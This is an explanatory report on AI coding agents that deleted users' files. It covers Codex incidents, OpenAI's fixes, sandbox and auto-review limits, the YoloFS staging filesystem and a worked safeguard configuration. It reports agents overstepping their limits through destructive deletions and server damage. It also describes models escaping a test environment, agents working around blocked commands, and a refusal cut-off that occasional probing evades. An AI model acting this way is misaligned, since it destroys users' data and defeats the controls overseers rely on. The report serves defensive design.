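OpenAI said Codex should not delete files in this way even in full-access mode. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) lists the measures Sottiaux announced: a change to the developer message (standing instructions the model receives with every task), steps to guide users towards safer permission modes, and more safeguards in the harness. Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem.

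The first change to the harness came the same day, in Codex version 0.144.5. Codex already blocked some dangerous commands by matching their text. Vaughan reports that the new version recognised more forms of forced `rm`, such as `rm -f -r`. It also gave clearer reasons when it blocked a command.

Two news summaries describe OpenAI's later fixes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables, stronger automated checks on risky deletions, and more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies a deletion command's target before running it, and that OpenAI removed one way users could enter full-access mode by accident.

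| Change | Judgment or enforcement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reuse `$HOME` | judgment | the model ignores or forgets it |
| Reinforcement learning | judgment | the error becomes rarer but remains possible |
| Wider detection of forced `rm` | enforcement, by a command filter | a script deletes files another way |
| Verifying the target of a deletion | unclear | depends on what does the checking |
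| Closing the accidental route to full access | enforcement, by keeping the sandbox on | users still choose full access |

The target check is probably the same change as the stronger automated checks. It could be a useful safeguard if the harness works out the real path and refuses if it is the home directory or the top of a drive. If the model does the checking, the check is just another instruction that the model may not follow. Renascence doesn't say whether the harness or the model does it.

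Preventing users from entering full-access mode by accident probably adds the most protection per user affected, because the kernel will again block operations that the sandbox forbids. None of the listed changes adds a kernel check to full-access mode itself. People who choose that mode get a better-trained model and a better filter, but otherwise depend on protections outside Codex, such as a separate account or a snapshot.

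Written safety instructions can themselves be run as commands. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from 4 August in which a Windows user asked Codex to examine records of earlier sessions. Codex tried to read one of these files but mistakenly gave Bash the file's name as a program to run. The file began with the model's safety instructions, which included `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of a command never to use. The example was in backticks, and Bash runs text in backticks as a command, so it deleted the user's home directory.

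Vaughan argues that this error bypassed the sandbox because the file was in the position of a program. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Codex had started Bash inside a working sandbox, the operating system would have applied the same limits whatever Bash was reading. The user may have been in full-access mode, or the Windows sandbox may have failed for some other reason. Either way, a harness can avoid this particular accident by describing forbidden commands in words.

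A harness could also make the original mistake harmless by setting `HOME` to an empty folder before it starts the agent's shell. Both `$HOME` and an unquoted `~` would then expand to that folder. This would have kept the invented command above from deleting Ana's files, and `rm -rf ~/` from wiping a Mac in December 2025. Some programs would no longer find their settings or login keys, so the harness would have to copy in the few that the task needs. A command that spelled out `/home/ana` would still reach the real files, so this works only as an addition to the sandbox.

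Reports of damage have continued since the fixes. In November 2026, the user lasertiger complained in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex, running the newer model GPT-6 Sol, had damaged a server's core software and containers after being told to reboot it. The user put the cost at more than $10,000. This failure differs from deleting `$HOME`, so a fix aimed at one variable could hardly have prevented it.

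### Did any deletion happen inside the sandbox?

Vaughan's July post says that none of the reported deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or its approval settings. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says the deletions "almost always" happened without these protections. Sottiaux, the one of the three who had seen the investigation, used the weakest wording, "most commonly", which leaves room for exceptions.

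Even if Vaughan is right about the public cases, there are too few of them to prove much. If half of all sessions ran in full-access mode and the sandbox made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three developers' incidents happened in full-access mode. People may also use full-access mode for larger and riskier jobs, which would lead to more accidents in that mode regardless of the sandbox's effect.

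The better reason to trust the sandbox is that the kernel refuses writes outside the permitted folders, whatever the model's reasons for attempting them. That reason applies to Shumer's documents but not to the project's files, which the agent needs to be able to change and can therefore delete. Zhong and colleagues' reports include deletions of project files that a sandbox had left writable. Such losses are probably less likely to make the news than a wiped Mac, partly because Git can often reverse them.

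Approval settings have failed too. Vaughan's own post describes an April 2026 case in which an agent rewriting a project from Python to Go treated the rewrite as complete enough for a clean-up and deleted the entire project. Auto-review had approved the command. The reviewing model could detect that the command deleted files, but a proper judgment also depended on whether the Go version was finished.

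Highly capable models also left an isolated test environment in July 2026, so confinement is not absolute.

### Why users turn sandboxes off

Sandboxes block a lot of legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues collected examples, including test suites, project builds and programs that needed the graphics processor. The agent responds to each failure by offering to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users disable the sandbox altogether.

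One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* turned on full access because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. The next day, the user asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to move some source code from the C: drive to D:. It deleted about 240 GB, including the user's downloads, and four recovery programs failed to restore the files. Full access had given the agent both drives, although it needed only one or two folders.

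Figures from inside OpenAI show how often a sandbox can interrupt its user. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox and the other 720 needed approval. At Ana's 500 commands a day, that would mean about 36 prompts. Some of OpenAI's staff avoided the prompts with rules that were far too broad. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, which lets any Python script delete any of the user's files. One person had given standing permission to a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

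OpenAI's main answer is auto-review. In the same illustration, the reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Ana would get about one question a week, few enough that she might read each one.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. It caught 99.3% of prompt injection test cases, but only 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say many of the extra misses were not serious. They don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, and testers found ways to mislead it.

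Auto-review is a large improvement on full-access mode, mostly because the sandbox stays on. However, according to OpenAI's documentation, it doesn't run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows, so an ordinary overwrite of a project file gets no review.

Cursor has adopted a similar system under the same name. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) also presents it as a remedy for prompt fatigue.

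Companies can also take the choice away from individual users. Vaughan describes a settings file, `requirements.toml`, where an administrator can set the weakest sandbox that anyone in the company may use. This prevents a frustrated programmer from switching to full access, but it also makes it harder to avoid a sandbox that doesn't suit the work. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes using Codex's logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or interrupts work and where its settings need adjusting. An administrator who enforces a minimum needs that kind of information, or programmers will move to another harness.

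For one person on one laptop, the most useful habit is to give the agent write access to a single extra folder when a task needs it. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises users to start with the default permissions and loosen them only for trusted projects or a clear need. Codex's `writable_roots` setting lists extra folders that the agent may change. The Windows user could have added one new folder on D: for the source code, and the kernel would still have protected the downloads beside it. Landlock and Bubblewrap don't let a running program gain access to more files, so the harness may have to restart the command, which takes seconds.

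## A filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review

A sandbox protects the files outside a project, but the agent can still damage the project itself. Staging can protect both by holding the agent's changes apart from the real files until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 damage reports, built a research filesystem called YoloFS that does this. They presented it in 2026 at SOSP, a conference on operating systems. The name refers to "YOLO mode", programmers' nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts.

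YoloFS runs on Linux, between the agent and the disk's ordinary filesystem, and the agent sees the whole disk through it. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. If the agent deleted Ana's home directory, it would look empty to the agent, but Ana would still see every file from her own terminal.

### A create, a delete and a rename

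The kernel holds an override tree in memory to keep the agent's view consistent. For each path the agent has changed, the tree points to a staged file in the store, to an original file or folder on the disk, or to nothing. If a path isn't in the tree, the agent sees the original. Whenever the tree changes, YoloFS adds a line to a journal on the disk.

Suppose `~/shop` contains the file `notes.txt` and the folder `photos`, and the agent runs three commands there. In the journal, `S` means staging a file, `D` deleting and `R` renaming. The brackets show what each path led to before the command.

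| Command | Line added to the journal | Change to the override tree |
|---|---|---|
| `touch todo.txt` | `S todo.txt 1 (nothing)` | `todo.txt` → staged file 1 |
| `rm notes.txt` | `D notes.txt (original notes.txt)` | `notes.txt` → nothing |
| `mv photos images` | `R photos images (original photos) (nothing)` | `images` → original `photos`; `photos` → nothing |

The agent now sees `todo.txt` and `images`, while the disk still holds `notes.txt` and `photos`. If Ana commits the changes, YoloFS's command-line program, `yolo`, adds `todo.txt` to the disk, deletes `notes.txt` and renames `photos` to `images`. If she aborts, `yolo` clears the tree, the store and the journal, and leaves the files on the disk unchanged. She can also leave the changes staged and decide later.

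Renaming is quick because `images` simply points to the original folder, so YoloFS doesn't have to copy any photos.

Overwriting a file adds an `S` line too. When `echo done > notes.txt` empties the file, YoloFS creates an empty file in the store and the original keeps its contents. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, staging also covers a project's Git history because YoloFS treats Git's commands as ordinary file operations.

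If a program opens an existing file to change part of it, YoloFS first copies the whole file into the store, which could be slow for a large database.

### A snapshot after every command

With staging alone, Ana would get one long list of changes at the end of a session, and she might have to abort all of them to undo one bad command. By default, YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, modified, renamed or deleted.

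A snapshot is a marker in the journal. After the marker, a change to a staged file creates a new version in the store and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, `yolo` replays the journal up to that point and gives the kernel the resulting tree. If the agent realises that `rm notes.txt` was a mistake, it can return to the snapshot taken after `touch todo.txt`. Replaying the first line of the journal produces a tree with only `todo.txt`, so `notes.txt` and `photos` reappear.

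Unlike a ZFS rollback, returning to a snapshot doesn't erase the changes made after it. Ana can still check the changes the agent undid, and the agent can restore them if undoing them was a mistake.

The old versions take up space. If an agent runs 100 commands that each add a line to a 1 GB log, and YoloFS copies the whole file each time, the store could grow by 100 GB.

### Rules about paths

Undoing changes doesn't help once the agent has read a password, so YoloFS can also block access beforehand. Each rule gives a path one of five settings: `allow`, `ask`, `read-only`, `deny` or `write-ask`, which permits reading but asks before any change. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies.

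When a command tries to access a path marked `ask`, the kernel pauses the command while `yolo` shows Ana the path, the operation and the program's name. She can allow or deny the access once, or save her answer as a rule. If she doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

Suppose the agent runs `cargo build`, the standard command for building projects written in Rust, and a malicious package in the project tries to read Ana's SSH key. A harness that requests approval for commands would show her only `cargo build`, which looks harmless. YoloFS would request permission for the program to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which she would have good reason to refuse.

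Answers about paths are also easier to reuse than answers about commands. A rule that denies access to `~/.ssh` applies to any program that tries to read it. A standing permission for `sed -i` is too broad, while a permission for one exact command may never apply again, since commands can be long. The longest that Codex wrote in the researchers' tests had 330 characters.

Ana can change the rules while the agent works, and each change takes effect at the next access. This avoids the main problem with separate accounts and sandboxes, which require her to predict what the agent will need. But YoloFS saves the rules for later sessions in the same project, so an `allow` she gives in a hurry will still apply next week.

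### Who can commit

Because the agent runs under Ana's account, YoloFS tells the agent's processes from hers by their root directories. On Linux, each process has a root directory, which is the folder that `/` refers to. YoloFS starts the agent's commands with the YoloFS view of the disk as `/`, while Ana's terminal uses the real disk. When a process tries to commit changes, answer a permission request or edit a rule, the kernel checks the process's root directory and refuses if it is the agent's.

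Scripts the agent starts have the same root, so they can't commit either. This makes YoloFS's protection much harder to remove than a harness's checkpoints or a `.git` folder.

The protection covers only what runs inside YoloFS. In Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, a hook sends each shell command through YoloFS. A harness's built-in editing tools may bypass this hook, so it is safer to start the whole harness inside YoloFS, an option that YoloFS's design page also describes. A service already running outside YoloFS, such as Docker, might still change the real files if the agent can give it instructions. An agent with administrator rights might be able to write to the disk directly.

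### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would notice damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did something destructive. For example, a code-checking tool deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the source code it had just packaged. The researchers asked an agent to run the command, without telling it to look for damage, and then compared the files with what a correct run should have left. Each run had a three-minute limit.

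They hid the damage in four ways, from a short, readable script to a compiled program without its source code. The table shows the results for Claude Code with YoloFS.

| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Agent undid it | Agent accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A script called by a build file | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A chain of three or more files | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A compiled program | 3 | 2 | 1 |
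| All | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The agent did about as well with compiled programs as with readable scripts. This makes sense, because it judged the list of changed files and didn't need to understand the command first. In one task, a formatting tool rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. Claude restored the earlier snapshot, then read the script and concluded that it was "not a legitimate formatter".

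Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. Copilot did the same, though it asked in a different task. Gemini CLI let the damage happen in nine tasks and failed to run the command in two. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in all 11, so Codex asked to run it outside the sandbox, but the prompt didn't indicate what the command would do.

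In the three cases that Claude accepted, the damage looked like part of the task. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude considered normal. An installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with default values, and Claude called the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The third command reset two configuration files, and Claude thought it had repaired them. These errors resemble the over-broad readings described earlier, for which a preview also works badly.

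The original files survived in all 11 cases of YoloFS's benchmark. The agent's corrections in eight of them depended on the model's judgment, but the kernel would have kept the originals intact even if the model had noticed nothing. *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 cases as caught, which is generous because the agent missed three and no person reviewed the changes to see whether they would have noticed.

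There were few tasks. If they were a random sample of hidden damage, the 95% confidence interval for the share this agent would undo would run from about 39% to 94%. The projects were also small, with 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers chose this size to make the damage easier to spot, which gave the agents without YoloFS a fair chance of finding it in advance. But it also helped the agent with YoloFS, because a deleted `README` is much easier to notice in a list of three changes than in a list of 3,000.

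Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Claude Opus 5 and the other models in the summer's incidents. YoloFS could help a newer model more, because the model might notice more of the damage afterwards, or less, because it might read the scripts more carefully beforehand.

The test also combines two features, the list of changed files and the ability to undo changes. Some of the improvement probably comes from the list alone, which a harness could print after each command without a new filesystem. The agent would still need a copy of the old files to repair any damage it found.

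### 112 routine tasks

A second test measured how often YoloFS interrupts ordinary work. Each of its 112 tasks required one operation, such as copying, deleting or searching, on a file or folder inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link. A program answered the permission prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex |
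|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| User interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| – inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| – outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| – through a symbolic link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Copilot needed 1.3 interactions per task and Gemini CLI needed 2.2. YoloFS needed fewer interactions than plain Claude Code mainly because it doesn't have to prompt Ana about work inside the project, where she can undo any change. Codex prompted just as rarely, but its changes to the project were immediate and permanent.

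The researchers counted an interaction only when the agent couldn't continue without the user, so their count leaves out the final review. If Ana reviewed and committed after every task, she would have about 1.4 interactions per task, more than with plain Claude Code. If she reviewed once after ten tasks, she would have about 0.5 per task. Reviewing changes also takes longer than clicking "allow".

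### Speed compared with Ext4 and OverlayFS

Linux already includes a filesystem, OverlayFS, that can stage changes. It shows a writable upper folder and a read-only lower folder as a single folder. When a program deletes a file from the lower folder, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper one. According to the Linux kernel documentation, in a copy hosted by AlmaLinux, the whiteout hides any file with the same name in the lower folder, but the file remains on the disk.

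OverlayFS works well for staging a whole session but less well for undoing single commands. Zhong and colleagues point out that renaming a large file in the lower folder makes OverlayFS copy it, and that each snapshot needs another layer. In their tests, creating files became slower as the layers built up, and OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS handled hundreds of snapshots without slowing down, because the kernel looks only at the current tree.

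YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB file within about 2% of the speed of Ext4, the standard Linux filesystem it ran on. OverlayFS matched Ext4 when reading data from the disk but was 12% to 23% slower at writing and at reading data already in memory. The file was in the staging area before the test began, so these figures exclude the time taken to copy it there.

The researchers also repeated a real series of changes to the Linux kernel, building it, editing files, rebuilding and saving each change in Git. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. An agent often waits several seconds for the model's next response, so either filesystem would be fast enough for Ana. YoloFS's undo and permission rules are better reasons to choose it than its speed.

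There are practical reasons not to choose it yet. It is new research software that runs inside the kernel, where a bug can crash the machine, and the paper covers only two versions of Linux.

### What decides whether changes are kept

Several other systems stage changes or copy files before a command. They differ most in what triggers the final step.

In YoloFS, the user decides what to commit. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which is designed for agents that try several solutions at once and doesn't require a person to decide. Each attempt gets its own view of the files, and the first to commit invalidates the others. An accompanying library can commit an attempt automatically when it succeeds, for example by passing the tests. This is convenient for fixing bugs, but if a fix passed its tests and also deleted Ana's notes, the deletion would go straight to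 the real files.

BranchFS needs no administrator rights and creates a branch in under 350 microseconds, however many files there are. But it was much slower than YoloFS in Zhong and colleagues' tests, adding more than two minutes to a 20-second build before a bug stopped it. Wang and Zheng also list a serious gap in its protection, which is that a symbolic link in the project leads to the real files if it gives a full path to somewhere outside the branch. The 614 junctions that exposed a developer's live files in September would pose this kind of danger.

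*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the project before running any command it can't classify as safe or forbidden. If the command reports an error, the sandbox restores the copy. If the command succeeds, the sandbox discards the copy. It restored the files in all 20 trials of failed commands. But most of the deletions described in this report came from commands that succeeded, so the sandbox would have kept their results.

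Yan gives the sandbox's overhead as 14.5%. The timings in the same paper don't support that figure, since a software installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Copying a 250 MB project took most of the extra time, so the delay would grow with the size of the project. YoloFS avoids the delay by copying a file only when something changes it.

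AgentFS, from the database company Turso, keeps the agent's changes to a project in a single database file. In an example from the documentation, running `rm -rf src/` in a session leaves the real folder intact. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* explains that most of the disk outside the project is read-only. A few folders in the home directory stay directly writable, including `~/.local`, where many people keep installed programs, so deletions there affect the real files. The agent can also read everything. Unlike YoloFS, AgentFS works on macOS as well as Linux.

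### When Ana edits the same file

Staging can cause Ana to lose work if she keeps editing files while the agent does. Suppose the agent stages a new version of `report.txt` at 2 pm, Ana adds a page to the real file at 3 pm, and she commits the agent's work at 4 pm. If the commit simply replaces the real file with the staged one, her page is lost. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems, and their description of committing doesn't include a check for this kind of conflict.

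Undoing a change can cause the same loss. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three methods of reversing an agent's edit after someone else had changed the file. Restoring the old file always erased the other person's work. A three-way merge, which compares both new versions with the original, kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the merge stopped and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

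*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) uses a similar merge when it commits the agent's changes. The agent works without prompts in a copy of the project, and the system compares the agent's version, the current file and the original before it changes anything. It can also run the project's tests on the merged result. From logs of 52 real coding sessions, Zhao calculates that asking the user only at boundaries such as commits would produce prompts on 1.1% of tool calls, compared with 28.5% under ordinary lists of allowed commands. If Ana's agent made 500 tool calls a day, she would get about six prompts instead of 143.

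Aegis OS also flags certain files at commit, including Git hooks and build files. This is a sensible precaution for any staging system, because a faulty build script that was harmless while staged may run under Ana's account after the commit.

### A long list and a tired reviewer

Staging replaces many small prompts with one large review, which is better only if Ana reads the list of changes. After a long session, that list might contain hundreds of files, and she has a strong incentive to accept it to get the finished work. She could easily accept the same three cases that Claude did, since a deployment script that moves files looks normal in a list.

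None of these tests measured how carefully people review staged changes. Zhong and colleagues used a program that answered every prompt with "allow". Zhao assumed that a person takes five seconds to answer each prompt, which is not enough time to check a list of 40 deleted files.

The format of the review also matters, because a line-by-line comparison suits code but is useless for a spreadsheet or a slide deck. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system for office work that shows changed cells in spreadsheets, changed slides in presentations and before-and-after previews of other files. Ana would probably notice an emptied column in such a view, but she would learn almost nothing from a message that `budget.xlsx` has changed.

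The YoloFS paper describes committing or aborting a session as a whole. If Ana finds one bad deletion among 40 good edits, she has to do extra work to keep the edits without the deletion. If she is tired, she may decide the file wasn't important and commit the whole session.

### Effects that no filesystem can undo

Staging works because the filesystem controls every copy of the file until the commit. It has no such control over anything that leaves the machine, and as Yan puts it, a snapshot can't make an HTTP request "un-sent". *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies actions by whether the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. Its examples of actions that fail this test are sending an email, posting in public and deleting a file from someone else's server.

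Staging would not have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's database in April, because the request changed no local files. Before that, the agent read the access token from the user's machine. YoloFS might have prevented this if the token was in a folder marked `ask` and the user had refused. Once the agent had the token, only a limit on its network access or on the token itself could have protected the database.

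Aborting a session also can't make a disclosed secret private again. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully reversible only if, among other things, nobody outside has seen it, so deleting a public message doesn't reverse the disclosure. If the agent reads Ana's password and sends it to the model as part of its working context, aborting the session restores every file, but Ana still has to change her password.

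One response is to delay actions that can't be undone. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls into one transaction and holds back irreversible effects until it can check the whole task. An email can wait in a queue for an hour without much harm. Delaying an action is harder when the agent needs its result to continue, such as when it creates a cloud server and then installs software on it.

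A system also has to identify which actions are irreversible, and that is often unclear. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-step scale. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI model, the new rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was stricter in 67. Some of the differences came from questions that a filesystem has no way to settle, such as who might already have seen a change and who has the authority to reverse it.

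The commit is also hard to reverse. When Ana accepts a staged deletion, `yolo` removes the real file. If she notices the mistake the next day, she will need a snapshot or backup from before the commit to restore the file.

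## How a harness can combine these protections: a worked configuration

YoloFS is still research software, so anyone who wants similar protection today has to combine existing tools. Suppose Ana has an Ubuntu laptop with a project in `~/shop`, photos sorted by year in `~/photos`, SSH keys in `~/.ssh` and a credential for Amazon's cloud in `~/.aws`. Her home directory is on ZFS. She uses Claude Code, though most of the steps also work with Codex.

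### Seven steps, cheapest first

The administrator here is Ana, using her password, or the IT department if a company owns the laptop. The times are rough guesses for someone comfortable in a terminal.

| Step | What Claude Code does by default | What Ana or an administrator does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lock the photos | relies on its permission checks | the administrator makes each finished year immutable | 5 minutes |
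| 2. Keep package changes with Ana | runs package commands with the rights of Ana's account | the administrator removes any passwordless `sudo`, and Ana runs package commands herself | 5 minutes |
| 3. Sandbox the shell and hide the keys | leaves the sandbox off and the keys readable | the administrator installs Bubblewrap and saves the settings below | 15 minutes |
| 4. Keep the project's history elsewhere | nothing | Ana commits and pushes before each session, to a server that rejects forced pushes | 15 minutes |
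| 5. Take snapshots | copies files before its own editing tools change them | the administrator lets Ana's account create snapshots but not destroy them, and Ana adds a hook that takes one before each shell command | 30 minutes |
| 6. Limit the cloud credential | nothing | the cloud account's administrator issues one that can't delete volumes or their backups | 1 hour |
| 7. Keep an offline backup | nothing | Ana buys a drive, makes a copy and tests a restore | 1 hour |

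If Ana's disk used Ext4, moving her files to ZFS for step 5 could take a day.

Step 3 needs these settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic, even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code runs commands without it if Bubblewrap is missing, unless `failIfUnavailable` is set. The third setting stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, Bubblewrap may also need an extra security profile to start.

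The last setting is there because sandboxed commands can normally read the whole disk, including credential files. A read rule in the sandbox's own settings would not restrict Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox. A permission rule restricts both the Read tool and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code also adds the rule to the sandbox. OpenAI explains that a Codex permission profile can similarly make chosen files unreadable.

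The agent can't push to the Git server because Ana's SSH keys are hidden from it, so Ana pushes the commits herself. A harness could also push for the agent without revealing a key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks that a push goes to the right branch and then adds the login token.

### Six failures

The table applies the setup to six failures, first with only the first three steps in place and then with all seven.

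| Failure | Steps 1–3 | All seven steps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean-up command names the home directory | prevented outside the project, not covered inside | prevented outside, undone inside | Ana needs a file that no snapshot contains |
| A clean-up script follows a link from the project to the photos | prevented | prevented | a link leads to another folder the agent may change |
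| A build script deletes source files | not covered | undone | nobody notices until the old snapshots are gone |
| The agent wants to remove a package that Ana needs | previewed | previewed | Ana approves the list without reading it |
| The agent deletes snapshots to free space | no snapshots yet | prevented | Ana runs the command for the agent |
| The agent deletes a cloud volume | prevented while the credential is hidden | prevented | the agent finds a stronger credential elsewhere |

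In the first case, Anthropic says that Claude Code still sends an `rm` command through its usual permission checks if it recognises the target as a critical path. If the command runs anyway, the sandbox protects everything outside the project. Inside the project, Claude Code's sandbox protects Git's hooks and settings but not the stored history. Codex does protect the history, so Claude Code users need step 4 more than Codex users do.

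The build script is the hardest of the six to catch, because the agent has permission to delete files in the project. A second hook could run `zfs diff` after each command and show the agent which files changed, much as YoloFS does.

`sudo` doesn't work inside Bubblewrap, so the agent has to give Ana any package command to run herself. She can run it with `apt-get -s` first to see what it would remove.

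The first three steps protect the cloud volume only until a task needs the cloud. Claude Code can then mask a credential by giving commands a placeholder and having a proxy insert the real value into requests to approved addresses. Masking prevents theft of the credential, but Anthropic notes that the requests still authenticate. A request to delete the volume would succeed if the credential allowed it, so step 6 is necessary whenever the agent does cloud work.

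Combining protections also creates new problems. If the disk fills up, the snapshot hook fails. Blocking the command is safer than running it without a snapshot, but this also blocks the commands that would free space, so the hook should alert Ana.

The hook works because Claude Code runs hooks outside the sandbox with Ana's full access. Claude Code's built-in editing tools also run outside it. Ana can sandbox the hooks and editing tools too by running the whole harness in Anthropic's separate sandbox program, but the hook might then be unable to reach ZFS. In that case, she would need a scheduled job outside the sandbox to take the snapshots.

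### Who may lift a protection, and for how long

Ana is both the user and the administrator of her laptop, and she often manages the cloud account too. The division of power therefore depends on the agent not having her password or main cloud login. A workable rule is that the agent can't lift any protection, Ana can open one extra folder for one session, and anything involving photos, packages or snapshots requires her password in a terminal where no agent is running.

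A downloaded project can also supply settings. Anthropic explains that if Ana forbids unsandboxed retries in her personal settings, the project can't allow them again, but it can still list commands to run outside the sandbox. If she puts the same setting in the managed settings file, which only an administrator can change, Claude Code ignores the project's list, so the managed file is the better place for the settings above.

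Exceptions often allow more than intended. Slides from UT Austin advise adding allow rules one at a time, when a prompt is annoying and you can explain why skipping it is safe. This is good advice, but in Claude Code an allow rule also approves retrying the same command outside the sandbox, unless the user has forbidden retries, so the explanation must also cover running the command without the sandbox.

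makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* shows the trade-off in a real team's settings, which hide the home directory from sandboxed commands but let every `git` command run outside the sandbox. They also allow access to all Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine talk to each other. If Docker is installed, its socket can give a program root access. The team probably had good reasons for these exceptions, but a mistaken `git clean` would run with the user's full rights if someone approved it.

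Time limits reduce the damage from a bad exception. If Ana gives the agent write access to one new folder a week and never revokes it, the agent can change 52 extra folders after a year. If each exception expires after an hour, the agent can change at most one extra folder at a time, for less than 1% of the week. Starting Claude Code with `--add-dir` gives it access to an extra folder for that session only.

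Some harnesses already allow narrow exceptions. In Claude Code's auto mode, permission to contact a new address can last for a single command. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an override that lets the user approve one denied action for one retry. The reviewing model also checks the retry and can deny it again.

For the photos, Ana can schedule the lock's return before she removes it:

`sudo systemd-run --on-active=1h chattr -R +i /home/ana/photos/2019`

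This makes the folder immutable again after an hour, even if she forgets. A restart cancels the timer, so she should check the folder if the laptop restarts within that hour.

### What the model reads after a refusal

When the kernel blocks a command, the model usually sees only an error such as "Read-only file system". This looks like an ordinary fault, which agents are expected to fix, so the model may try another way to do the task, as Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests.

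Codex treats a reviewer's refusal differently from a sandbox error. OpenAI says the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. If the review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

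A harness could add a similar message when the sandbox blocks a change:

> The sandbox blocked a change to /home/ana/photos. Ana set this limit on purpose. Do not make the same change with another command, script or tool. Continue with work that does not need that change, or stop and ask her.

The message forbids deleting the file by any means, since an agent told only that `rm` is forbidden may try to delete it with Python. It also doesn't say how to override the limit, unlike the error messages from `rm` and `pip`. A harness should use this wording only when it knows that the limit is deliberate. If the cause is a broken sandbox, the model should report the fault. There seems to be no published comparison of different wordings, so nobody knows how much they help.

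The model can ignore any message, so Codex also has a cut-off. It interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. An agent that alternated between refused and approved requests would trigger the cut-off at its 19th request. An agent that was refused on every sixth request would never trigger it, because any 50 consecutive requests would include at most nine refusals. The cut-off therefore stops an agent that keeps trying the same thing, but not one that occasionally tests what it is allowed to do during a long task.

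### Few prompts and a record of refusals

With this setup, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking. The remaining prompts are mainly for new network addresses, deletions of critical paths and commands in unusual forms, such as `FOO=bar npm test`, which sets a variable in front of the command. The invented example of the Codex accident in July also set a variable, `HOME`, in front of a test command.

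If Ana still gets too many prompts, she should look for the limit that causes them. OpenAI advises fixing the sandbox's boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same requests. It suggests adding narrowly scoped writable folders and allowing specific commands such as `cargo test`, but not broad ones such as `python`.

Ana can use the log of refusals to find where the boundary is wrong. If a build fails 20 times because it can't write to one cache folder, she should probably allow writes to that folder. Twenty attempts to read `~/.ssh` during a formatting task would be a reason to stop the agent. Each log entry needs the time, the command, the path and any later exception.

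Denials can be hard to record. Codex's command for testing its sandbox can log them on macOS, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists no such option for Linux. A harness can search a command's output for error messages, but it will miss any that a script hides. YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this problem by recording each access it blocks.

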